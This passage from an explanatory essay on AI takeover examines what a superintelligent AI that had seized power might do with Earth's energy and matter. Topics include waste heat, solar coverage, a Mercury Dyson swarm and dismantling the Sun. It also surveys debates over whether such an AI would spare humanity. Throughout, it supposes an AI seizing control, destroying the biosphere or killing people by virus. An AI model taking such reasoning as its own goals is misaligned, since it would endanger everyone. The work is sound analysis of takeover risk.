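The calculation also mixes two kinds of temperature. A k of 10 assumes that the surface starts at 254 K, the Earth's effective temperature, but it is actually 288 K. Correcting this brings the limit forward by only about five years, because exponential growth covers even large differences quickly. Accounting for the runaway greenhouse makes more difference, because energy use needs to grow only 1,150-fold to trigger it. At 15% a year, that takes 47 years from the present total, or nearly 90 from AI's real starting point. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR, 2026), a blog post on the paper, makes a simpler version of this criticism: the Earth would become uninhabitable for people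 long before it reached 373 K, so 67 years is an upper bound.

It is an upper bound only if growth never slows, and growth usually does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how a brake on growth is typically negligible at first and dominates later. Nachtrieb and Smith name several possible brakes on AI, including electricity prices and better hardware, but leave them out of the equations. They also calculate how long the sea's deuterium would last, ignoring heat. At 15% growth, the economy would be releasing so much heat by the time the fuel ran out that the Earth would have to be hotter than 7,000 K to radiate it away, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. Heat would therefore end growth on the planet long before a fuel shortage did. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) also treats the planet's ability to shed heat as an eventual limit on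 what AI can produce, even with carbon-free energy.

These forecasts assume that humans still run the economy. An AI that had taken over might expand much faster than 15% a year. If its non-solar energy use started at the present human level and doubled every year, it would reach the runaway limit in just over ten years.

For now, heat from data centres warms only their surroundings at most, and even that is disputed. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers are so hot their ‘heat island’ effect is raising temperatures*, reported on a study that found warming up to six miles away. Masley calculated that their exhaust heat could explain no more than 3% of the measured land warming.

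### Whether heat would drive the computers into space

Waste heat is one of the better arguments for expecting an AI to leave the Earth alone. The commenter on *Prediction* who preferred solar orbit pointed out that a sphere has the least surface area for its volume, which leaves the least area for radiating heat. Even if the AI built only on the surface, the rock underneath would be useless for cooling.

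An ideal flat radiator in space at 350 K (77 °C), roughly the temperature of a busy chip, gives off about 850 watts per square metre from each side, or 1,700 in total. The Earth can shed only about 45 more watts per square metre than it does now. Each square metre of radiator therefore sheds as much waste heat as nearly 40 square metres of the planet could, and the AI could keep adding radiators.

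Zhu and Zhu warn that space is not an ideal place to cool computers, because it has no air or water to carry their heat away. They estimate that a cluster using gigawatts of power would need several square kilometres of radiators, which agrees with the figure above of about 0.6 square kilometres per gigawatt. That is a lot of hardware for one data centre, but an AI able to cover the Earth with panels could surely make it.

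*Prediction* suggests that computers on the Earth could run on the planet's internal heat instead of sunlight. Balbi and Lingam put the steady flow of heat from radioactive rocks at 0.074 watts per square metre, only about twice present human energy use. The AI could extract the interior's stored heat faster than that, but doing so would warm the surface just as fusion does.

So the Earth would be a poor place for a very large computer that had to run for thousands of years. Over a few decades, heat would be much less of an obstacle, because the sea can absorb so much of it. Warming all the oceans by ten degrees takes about 5.4 × 10^25 joules. Fusion plants producing a thousand times the power humanity uses would need more than 80 years to release that much, even if none of it escaped to space. An AI that pumped its waste heat into deep water could build a great deal before the heat interfered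 with its machines, though much sea life would die.

### Lovelock's hope for a shared interest in a cool planet

James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia theory, which holds that living things help keep the Earth fit for life, thought that a shared need to keep the planet cool would make humans and machines allies. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, Lovelock (2020) uses "cyborgs" for intelligent machines that design and build themselves. He expected them to need people and other living things, at least at first, because life helps keep the Earth cool. Humans and machines would therefore not go to war, and "Gaia will keep the peace." He said in an interview in Science Focus, *James Lovelock*, that the cyborgs would be obliged, in their own interests, to help.

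Electronics can run well above 50 °C, which Lovelock thought was roughly the limit for both people and cyborgs, according to Euronews (2019). Manufacturers rate ordinary chips for up to 70 or 85 °C, and chips for cars for up to 125 °C. NASA engineers have run circuits made of silicon carbide, a tougher material, for three weeks in a chamber as hot as the surface of Venus, at about 460 °C. Machines do work better in the cold, because the minimum energy for erasing a bit rises in proportion to temperature. But warming the surroundings from 288 to 320 K raises that minimum by only 11%, and Zhu and Zhu note that present chips typically use about 100,000 times the minimum.

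Lovelock also gives a better reason for the limit in *Gaia's Fever*. He argues that if the Earth's average temperature passed 47 °C, water vapour would drive the planet into a state like that of Venus, impossible even for "silicon-based intelligence". No known computer could work on a surface at 1,400 K, so machines on the Earth would have to avoid a full runaway greenhouse effect. It is much less certain that a runaway would start at 47 °C. Goldblatt and Watson describe a hot, steamy climate at about that temperature that could in principle remain stable, and Lovelock conceded that "we just do not know" the answers to such questions.

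Even machines that wanted a cool planet would need living things only if nothing else could cool it as well. Lovelock himself suggested that cyborgs might cover large areas of land with mirrors. Goldblatt and Watson describe another method, a cloud of small sunshades between the Earth and the Sun. Blocking 1.8% of the sunlight would offset about 6 watts per square metre, or 150 times the waste heat that humanity now produces.

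An AI with fusion power could block all sunlight from reaching the Earth. It could then release 238 watts of its own heat per square metre, 6,000 times present human energy use, without raising the Earth's effective temperature. The planet would suit the machines as well as it does now, but no plant could grow by sunlight.

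## Whether an AI would build on Earth first, in space first, or wait

Even if an AI could build anywhere in the solar system, it would have to start with the machines it had, and just after a takeover nearly all of them would be on Earth. Whether it then covered the planet would depend largely on how fast its industry grew there and how soon it could grow as fast elsewhere.

### How many doublings the Earth allows

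Industrial expansion is growth in which factories, power plants and machines produce more factories, power plants and machines. Its doubling time is the time the whole industrial base takes to double in size. An economy that starts at human energy use, 2 × 10^13 watts, and doubles every d years will after t years use

P = 2 × 10^13 × 2^(t/d) watts.

Ten doublings would raise such an economy's energy use to the output of a planet covered with ordinary solar panels, and another 34 would raise it to the Sun's whole output. Fusion wouldn't keep the economy on Earth for much longer, because waste heat from fusion could set off a runaway greenhouse effect at about the level of energy use that a panel-covered planet could supply.

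The number of doublings is fixed, so the doubling time decides how long each stage lasts.

| Doubling time | From human energy use to a covered Earth | From there to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 27 years (the average since 1850) | 270 years | 920 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | 170 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 34 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | just under 3 years |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | about 8 months |

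Most of the expansion would happen near the end. If the area covered by panels doubled every year, they would cover only about 3% of the planet after five years and half of it after nine.

Nobody knows which row would apply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and that explosive industrial growth would likely follow. Today's solar panels would limit that growth because they take one to three years to generate the energy used to make them. An economy that ran on them and spent all its power on making more would double every eight months to two years. The bottom rows need equipment that takes much less energy to build. Such equipment is at least physically possible, since duckweed makes more duckweed from sunlight, water and air and can double in about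 two days.

A shorter stage on Earth would be no milder, because the panels would stay in place and keep generating electricity after the AI turned its attention to space.

### The ground against orbit

The Earth has the mines, smelters, chip factories, ports and power lines, as well as air and water to carry heat away from machines. But its gravity is strong, so lifting material off it takes a lot of energy. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) puts the minimum energy for lifting a kilogram clear of the Earth at 63 megajoules, compared with 13 for Mars, 9 for Mercury, 3 for the Moon and almost nothing for the asteroids.

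The energy needed for launch is a weak reason to build on Earth first. Reaching low orbit takes about half as much energy as escaping the Earth, though rockets waste most of the energy in their fuel. SpaceX's Starship carries roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to put about 100 tonnes into orbit, which is some 500 megajoules of fuel per kilogram of cargo. In constant sunlight in space, a 20% efficient panel generates about 270 watts per square metre. An ordinary panel weighing 11.6 kilograms per square metre would therefore take about eight months to generate as much energy as its launch fuel contained, and a light one weighing 1 kilogram per square metre would take about three weeks.

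The shortage of rockets is a better reason to build on Earth first. Collecting as much electricity in orbit as a covered Earth would generate takes about 7 × 10^13 square metres of panels, which would weigh 70 billion tonnes at one kilogram per square metre. Musk has talked of 10,000 Starship launches a year, which would lift about a million tonnes. At that rate, launching the panels would take 70,000 years. The panels for a covered Earth would weigh over eighty times as much, but the AI could move them by ship and lorry, and the world's ships already carry about 12 billion tonnes of cargo a year.

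Space has advantages once the equipment is there. A panel in the right orbit has no night or weather, and it receives over seven times as much light as an average patch of the Earth's surface. It also needs less glass because no hail will hit it. The AI can keep adding radiators to shed waste heat.

The AI would have good reason to put its industry in space, but launching it all from the ground would be hard. The obvious solution is to launch a small set of machines that can build the rest from material on the Moon, the asteroids or Mercury.

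### Orbital data centres in 2026

Companies are already trying to move computing into orbit, though they have barely begun. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The company described them as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to a public notice from the FCC (2026). The term, named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, means a civilisation that uses all the energy its star produces.

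A week later, Musk forecast that space would be the cheapest place for AI in 36 months, "but probably closer to 30", which means between August 2028 and February 2029. He also predicted that by early 2031 SpaceX would be launching more AI capacity every year than the total then running on Earth. Ma (2026), in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, compared the 10,000 launches a year this would require with the company's record of 165.

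On 25 November 2026 the FCC gave SpaceX permission to deploy up to a million orbital data centre satellites, over the objections of Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (Slashdot, *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites*, 2026). The licence requires SpaceX to deploy all million satellites in the constellation, called Starmind, by 2040 (Inquisitr, *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites*, 2026). None was in orbit a day after the approval (FRANKBRILLJR, *Elon Musk Can Now Put a MILLION AI Data Centers in Space*, 2026). SpaceX plans to launch the first in late 2027, and the obstacles include heat, radiation, repairs and launch costs (Open Magazine, *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*, 2026).

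That leaves less than a year and a half between the first satellite and the end of the period in which Musk expects orbit to become the cheapest place for AI. His prediction for 2031 looks even harder to meet. According to Heffernan's *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026), the full constellation could carry 175 gigawatts of computing, or 175 kilowatts per satellite. If AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, as Nachtrieb and Smith estimated, it drew about 50 gigawatts. Matching even that in one year would mean launching nearly 300,000 satellites, and AI on the ground has grown a great deal since 2024.

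Google is working on a similar idea, Project Suncatcher, which would put AI chips on solar-powered satellites. A prototype could fly in 2027. Its engineers wrote in 2025 that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram before the cost of launching and running such a system came close to the energy costs of a data centre on the ground. They thought this was possible by the mid-2030s, several years later than Musk's date. Deutsche Bank, in a note that Ma cites, thought the remaining problems were more about engineering than physics.

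The cooling requirements support the bank's view. Musk said cooling would be less of an issue in space, while his critics often argue that it makes the plan unworkable. At the radiator temperature assumed earlier, 77 °C, a 175-kilowatt satellite would need about 100 square metres of radiator and more than 600 square metres of 20% efficient solar panel. Together these are a lot of structure to launch and keep working, but the panels account for most of the area.

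Prices would matter little to an AI that owned all the rockets, but these projects show how small its foothold in space would be. The finished Starmind constellation would use less than 1% as much power as humanity does, and its power use would have to double 51 more times to reach Kardashev II. An AI that took over before 2030 would have Earth's factories and perhaps a few thousand computers in orbit.

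### A swarm made from Mercury

The best-known plan for collecting the Sun's whole output is to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a Dyson sphere made of separate solar collectors. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg proposed it in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a study of how easily a civilisation could colonise other galaxies. The swarm would power the launch of probes to every galaxy within reach, which they found would take no more than about six hours of the Sun's energy.

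Their plan depends on a feedback loop. Collectors power the mining of Mercury, the mined material becomes more collectors, and those power more mining. They assumed that:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful energy.
- A tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, while processing and waste take the rest.
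- Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.
- Material takes five years to go from the ground to a working collector in orbit.

A rough calculation shows why this grows so fast. Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9,000 watts per square metre, so each square metre of collector delivers 3,000 watts, of which 300 go to lifting material. At nine megajoules per kilogram, 300 watts lifts about a tonne a year, enough for some 135 square metres of new collector. Over five years, one square metre sends up the material for nearly 700 more. Six five-year rounds would turn the original square kilometre into a swarm with enough area to surround the Sun.

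Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong says that power would not increase for the first five years because the material would still be in transit. It would then jump when the first generation of collectors started up, and again with the next. He thought humanity could build the first square kilometre of collectors in perhaps 15 years if the entire world wanted to.

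Other estimates are much longer. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), a search for alien swarms, expected construction to take much longer than 1,000 years and compared it with cathedrals and the Great Wall of China. But building a cathedral doesn't produce more builders, as self-replicating machines would. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposed making 5.5 billion satellites on Mars, which would match humanity's energy use, less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output, within fifty years of starting. Whether a swarm takes decades or millennia depends mostly on whether machines can do all the work of making more machines, including the chips and the repairs. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that they can, and a superintelligence that had dispensed with human workers would presumably have solved that problem already.

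#### The problem of melting machinery

The collectors have to send their energy back to Mercury, where much of it would end up as heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the planet received the Sun's whole output as heat, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 K, and Mercury's rock melts at around 2,000 K. On this analysis, the machines would reach their heat limit about two decades into the project. If half the energy lifted rock and half became heat, clearing the planet would take about 50 years at 4,000 K, 850 years at 2,000 K and more than 13,000 years at 1,000 K.

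This is a serious objection to dismantling Mercury in 31 years, but it matters less if the AI just wants a great deal of power soon. A swarm with a hundredth of the area needs about a hundredth of the planet, which machines could lift in some 14 years without heating the ground past 2,000 K. That swarm would still deliver about 60 billion times as much power as humanity uses. Thinner collectors would need less material, and the AI could also mine asteroids, which are cold, spread out and easy to launch from.

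#### Whether the swarm would overtake the Earth in time

One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury would deliver about three gigawatts. The swarm's output would have to double nearly 13 times to match the human economy's power use before it could become the AI's main source of power. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm in 31 years would require an average doubling time of about seven months.

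Suppose industry on Earth doubles every year and the swarm doubles every seven months. Panels would cover the Earth after ten years, but the swarm would need almost 13 years to supply as much power as those panels. The AI could therefore start both projects on the same day, prefer space from the beginning, and still cover the Earth before the swarm matched the panels' output.

A larger start would change this. If the AI sent a thousand square kilometres of collectors instead of one, the swarm would overtake the panels on Earth in less than four years, when they covered only about 1% of the planet, an area somewhat smaller than Australia. The collectors alone would weigh four million tonnes, so the AI would need a large fleet of rockets first. Once the swarm was ahead, building more panels on the ground would seem a poor use of any robots that could do more elsewhere, but robots on Earth can't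 easily help on Mercury and might as well go on covering the ground if they had nothing better to do.

#### When the Earth would lose its sunlight

Keeping solar panels off the ground would not save the forests if the swarm then blocked the Earth's sunlight. People on Earth would notice little for most of the construction period, because nearly all the loss comes in the last two or three years. A swarm that doubles every seven months and covers the whole sky around the Sun in year 31 covers less than 1% of it four years earlier. It blocks about 2.5% of the Earth's sunlight three years before completion, 9% two years before and 29% one year before.

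Collectors would also get in each other's way. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres* (2023) considers many small satellites in random orbits that avoid collisions but not each other's shadows. If their total area is τ times the area of a sphere around the Sun at the same distance, they catch a share of the light equal to

1 − e^(−τ).

A swarm with as much area as the sphere (τ = 1) therefore catches about 63% of the sunlight, and the Earth receives about 37% of its usual amount. Twice the area would leave the Earth about 14%, and three times the area would leave it 5%. An AI that arranged the orbits carefully could block nearly all the light with less material, or it could leave a gap for the Earth.

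If a swarm of solar collectors blocked the Sun, the Earth might go dark without freezing. The swarm would have to give off the energy it used, which it would do as infrared radiation. If it radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power as it does now, but in a form that plants can't use. If the AI stored the energy or aimed its radiators away from the Earth, the land would freeze within months and the deep ocean over centuries.

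### Taking the Sun apart

Catching sunlight may be a poor way to use a star. Mass can in principle be converted into energy, but Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its life. An AI with better methods than fusion could draw on the remaining mass, which holds more than 99.9% of the Sun's energy.

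*On Eating the Sun* predicts that AIs will turn at least half of the Sun into machines, fuel and the like within 10,000 years, whether a single AI is in charge or several are competing. The essay relies on the physicist Seth Lloyd's result that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is locked up in its mass. On this view, an AI needs energy far more as material for computers than as power to run them, and the Sun holds almost all the energy within four light years. The essay adds that "eating the Earth" would probably supply enough computing power to work out how to convert the Sun.

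The Sun's gravity makes removing its material much harder than dismantling Mercury. Harry lists the energy for lifting a kilogram off the Sun as 20,000 megajoules, but the Sun's escape velocity of 618 kilometres per second implies about 190,000. Lifting half of the Sun would then take about 1.9 × 10^41 joules, equal to its entire present output for some 16 million years. Finishing in 10,000 years would take 1,600 times the Sun's present power.

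Fusing the lifted hydrogen could supply the power needed for lifting. Fusing one kilogram releases enough energy to lift more than 3,000 other kilograms, so the schedule breaks no law of physics. But if a tenth of the lifting power were lost as heat, the Earth would receive 160 times as much heat as it now gets from sunlight, and its effective temperature would rise to about 900 K.

Removing matter from the Sun slowly would keep the Earth habitable for longer. Harry simulated removing 5 × 10^19 kilograms a year, which would require about 1% of the Sun's power. Smaller stars burn their fuel more slowly, and in the simulation the Earth stayed in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. But Harry was trying to keep the planet habitable, and an AI that wanted matter quickly would have no reason to choose that rate.

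### Waiting for a colder universe

An AI might do better still by saving its energy. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = kT ln 2 joules,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the heat. Computers can avoid some erasures but not all, because they have to correct errors. Space is now at about 3 K and cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will settle at about 2.7 × 10^−30 K in 1.4 trillion years, when each joule will pay for about 10^30 times as many erasures as it does today. They suggest that old civilisations may be aestivating, which is what animals do when they sleep through a hot summer, and that this is why nobody has seen any.

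The gain would probably be smaller in practice. Below about 10^−8 K, quantum effects rather than heat start to limit error correction. Space will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, and a joule will then support roughly 300 million times as much computation as it does now.

For an AI that wanted as much computing as possible, this would make covering the Earth look very wasteful, and building a Dyson swarm too if the AI spent the energy as it arrived. Matter can be stored for a very long time, and the Sun will lose less than a thousandth of its mass by shining. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Earth's mass, if the AI could convert it all to energy, would power more computation in the far future than burning the whole observable universe would today. A patient AI could therefore leave the Earth alone for a very long time and lose almost nothing. But the civilisations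 in the paper expand to take control of raw materials before they go dormant, and an AI worried about rivals would have the same reason to secure the solar system first.

The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson think the argument for waiting is mistaken. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), they point out that a computer can dump its disorder into anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be, not only into empty space. For example, heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can drive an engine that erases bits until the two objects reach the same temperature. Each bit of order used up this way erases one bit of error, however warm the universe is at the time, so waiting for the universe to cool gains nothing.

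They argue that waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all the order in it. Until then, the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible, including inert matter, because even an empty insulated box can trap radiation now and serve as a warm reservoir when space is colder. If they are right, an AI whose goal is computation has no thermodynamic reason to leave the Earth for later, and it could use the planet's hot interior, under a cold sky, as one such reservoir.

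## What leaving Earth habitable would cost an AI, and whether it would pay

An AI that moved most of its industry into space could still keep the Earth habitable. It would have to let sunlight through its swarm of solar collectors and hold back its factories on the ground while the ones in space were still small. By doing this, it would give up a share of its eventual resources. Both sides of the argument agree that this share is probably tiny, but they disagree about whether an AI would give it up.

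### The price in sunlight

An AI that captured all the sunlight except what reaches the Earth would give up about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output, a little less than one part in two billion.

That figure assumes a gap that follows the Earth exactly, which is hard to arrange because collectors at Mercury's distance circle the Sun in 88 days and would keep drifting across it. The simplest solution is to keep them out of the whole ring of sky that the Earth passes through in a year. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is about 8.5 × 10^−5 radians wide, and a ring of that width covers a fraction of the sky equal to half that number, or about 4 × 10^−5. Leaving the ring clear would therefore give up nearly 100,000 times as much sunlight as leaving only the gap.

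Even this estimate is too low for a swarm at Mercury's distance, because it treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and the Earth gets light from all of it. Where that light crosses Mercury's orbit, it forms a beam about 860,000 kilometres wide. A ring of that width kept clear of collectors would let through 0.7% of the Sun's light. The AI could cut this loss to about 1.4 × 10^−5 of the Sun's light by turning collectors edge-on whenever they crossed the beam. A second set of collectors, just inside the Earth's orbit, could catch most of the light that would otherwise miss the planet.

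All these figures are shares of one star's output. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that a civilisation starting from the Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies, and a galaxy like ours has at least 100 billion stars. An AI that meant to use them all would lose very little by giving up 0.7% of the Sun's output, and would lose more by starting late.

### The price in delay

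In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". He thought people who expect AI to advance very suddenly should guess hours or days. In Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths, Greenblatt estimated that the slowdown would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

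Neither showed a calculation, but a rough one is possible. Suppose that an AI limits its industry on Earth to a hundredth of what it could have built, so its industry in space starts out a hundred times smaller. Making up a factor of 100 takes about 6.6 doublings, so the delay is 6.6 weeks if industry doubles every week, 6.6 months if it doubles every month, and 6.6 years if it doubles every year. These figures are probably too high, because a hundredth of a covered Earth would still supply almost ten times as much power as humanity uses, which is plenty for launching the first factories. But a guess of one month still depends on very fast growth.

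A delay costs resources because the universe is expanding at an increasing rate, which carries distant galaxies out of reach for good. Ord's figures allow the following conversion:

1. A signal that leaves the Earth today at the speed of light can eventually reach any galaxy that is now within 16.5 billion light years.
2. A signal that leaves a year later falls one light year short of that limit, measured in today's distances. The radius of the reachable region has shrunk by one part in 16.5 billion.
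3. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks three times as fast, by one part in 5.5 billion a year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies.
4. A month's delay costs a twelfth of that, or one part in 60 billion.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10^−13 | about a hundredth of one |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10^−11 | about a quarter of one |
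| 1 year | 2 × 10^−10 | 3 |
| 5 years | 1 × 10^−9 | 15 |
| 1 million years | 2 × 10^−4 | 3 to 4 million |

Christiano estimated that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources in total from killing humans, and the loss from a month's delay falls within that range. Greenblatt estimated that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, allowing for a delay of up to five years. Only the slowest case above, in which industry doubles once a year, gives a slightly higher figure.

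Ord finds that a delay loses nearly the same share of the reachable galaxies at any probe speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards. The size of the loss depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord also calculates that a year's wait would make up for the galaxies lost if it made the spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. An AI might well spend longer than a month improving its first probes.

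### Cheaper ways to keep people alive

Of the three options Greenblatt ranks, preserving the Earth would require the largest sacrifice from the AI. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruined the planet outside would require less, and keeping only uploads, which are working digital copies of people's minds, would require the least. Greenblatt suggests that uploads would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, which at Ord's rate is equivalent to less than two days of delay.

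Greenblatt gives no separate figure for shelters, but if each person needs 500 watts of electricity for synthetic food and another 500 for everything else, eight billion people need 8 × 10^12 watts, less than half of what humanity uses now. The Earth receives about 20,000 times the shelters' needs in sunlight, so an AI that merely wanted people to survive could cover the whole planet with solar panels and set aside 0.04% of their output for the shelters.

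An AI's concern for people would not necessarily protect the Earth. Greenblatt says an AI with an extremely small motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere. Sparing the planet would take a somewhat stronger motive or a different one, such as a wish to let people go on living as they choose.

Uploading would protect even less. Greenblatt counts it as death unless people agree to it or would accept it after thinking it over. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes thought an AI might prefer uploads because it could rebuild a solar system for them later if it found a reason to. Greenblatt replied that keeping people physically alive doesn't take many more resources, and that an AI that saved them would probably do so because it cared somewhat about what they wanted.

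### A billionaire and $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks an AI wouldn't spare the Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, head of the luxury goods company LVMH. Arnault had about $170 billion, and the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth, applied to that fortune, comes to $77.18. Arnault won't send you $77, even though he would never miss it.

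Arnault could send it "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky says the argument depends almost entirely on those words and very little on the $170 billion. Arnault also couldn't grant every request, because he would run out of money after about two billion of them. On the same scale, keeping a ring of the sky clear just inside the Earth's orbit would cost him about $7 million, and the wide ring at Mercury's distance about $1.3 billion.

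Readers of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* soon pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another reader objected that humanity is asking to keep something it already has, not to be given a gift.

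A third commenter answered with an imaginary speech by GPT-100, a distant successor to today's chatbots. GPT-100 says that if it gave humans a planet, GPT-99 and GPT-98 would each want one too. It adds that humans did little for the Neanderthals and put their national parks mostly on land that nobody needed for much else. Someone replied that humans have a special claim because they started the chain of AIs.

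Arnault's charity does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, since Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. The comparison with Arnault shows that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to do so, which is all Yudkowsky says he meant by it. It can't show whether an AI would have its own reason to leave Earth habitable.

Nate Soares similarly argues that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the forests, so plentiful sunlight gives it no reason to leave the forests alone. He also thinks killing people would be easier than guarding forever against their building a rival superintelligence. The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed, arguing that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to each human using little more than the resources needed to feed that person.

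Matthew Barnett, another researcher, argued that violence would also have drawbacks for an AI. People would fight to avoid being taken apart, other AIs might stop trusting an AI that did this, and it would gain very little from the atoms in a human body because the same elements are available everywhere else. A critic replied that a superintelligence might kill everyone with a virus or microscopic machines before anyone could resist. Barnett's argument gives an AI a better reason to avoid attempting a takeover than to treat people gently after one. By then the fight would be over, and the AI would stand to gain the use of the whole planet rather than the atoms in people's bodies.

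### Whether people could pay for the sunlight

Perhaps humans could trade their work for the sunlight. The usual argument for this is again the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo worked out in the early nineteenth century. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both gain even though Freedonia is better at making both goods.

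Trading partners gain compared with being left alone, but after a takeover humans couldn't insist on being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that Ricardo's theory assumes both sides own themselves and can refuse to trade. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, it would still make sense to have the Portuguese produce whatever they were relatively best at, but the dictator would decide whether they got anything for it.

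The essay also corrects a detail in Yudkowsky's argument. He wrote that Ricardo's law doesn't imply that Europeans could grow richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land. The law does imply this, but it doesn't imply that trading would make the Europeans richer than taking the land would, and "sometimes a conqueror takes both" the land and the labour.

Even an AI willing to trade would leave people the sunlight only if what they offered was worth more to it than its other uses for the light. The Earth receives 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or about 21 million watts for each of eight billion people. Ordinary solar panels would turn each person's share into about 4 million watts of electricity, enough to run more than 3,000 of the AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, so the average person would have to be worth more to the AI than all of those chips. People in shelters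 would use 1,000 watts each, so each would only have to be worth more than one chip, but the AI would be able to build much better chips.

Human help might even have negative value to an AI, if the AI had to supervise people and got worse results. A commenter on the essay about horses made a similar comparison, asking how much you would have to save before you let a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.

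Another commenter there said the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and, more recently, around 6.65 million. The number rose again because people enjoy riding, not because horses found new work. Soares gives the same reason for the horses that remain. He adds that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would keep them alive too, but that nobody knows how to build such an AI.

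*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives reasons to think people would do better than horses did. Engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but AIs may not be for people. People can use new technology to become more productive. They will also own the AIs and spend some of the profits on things other people make. A takeover would end that ownership. *On comparative advantage and AGI* shares Yudkowsky's doubt that human work would pay enough to live on.

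#### An economy in which the strong take what they want

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models an economy based on strength instead of trade, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker at no cost. If an AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, the only stable outcome is that it takes everything. If it wants less than the total, people keep the rest.

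Gans then supposes that acquiring strength uses up resources. The AI keeps getting stronger as long as the resources it can newly seize are worth more than those it uses to gain the added strength. People might then keep whatever would take too many resources to seize, but after a takeover little on Earth would be that hard to take.

The model also gives a possible reason to hope that a takeover wouldn't happen. Suppose that a paperclip-making AI can become stronger only by switching on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI could then rob the first, so a clever paperclip maker would never switch it on. But this wouldn't restrain an AI that had already taken over.

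### Why a slight concern might be enough

Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern at all for humans might kill them for their resources, but he doubts that an AI would be so indifferent. He argues that an AI would gain so little by killing people that "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate".

Christiano bases his argument on how humans behave. The world's yearly income is roughly $100 trillion, so a trillionth of it is $100. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expects AIs to form their preferences in a similarly messy way, and humans would be prominent in that process because they built the AIs. He also admits a slight preference could be hostile.

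Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But the AI might satisfy that concern with something other than existing people. Humans who set out to protect nature might end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer, and an AI that was fond of people might likewise replace them with an improved version. On this view, an AI that cares slightly about exactly the right thing is almost as hard to build as one that shares all our values.

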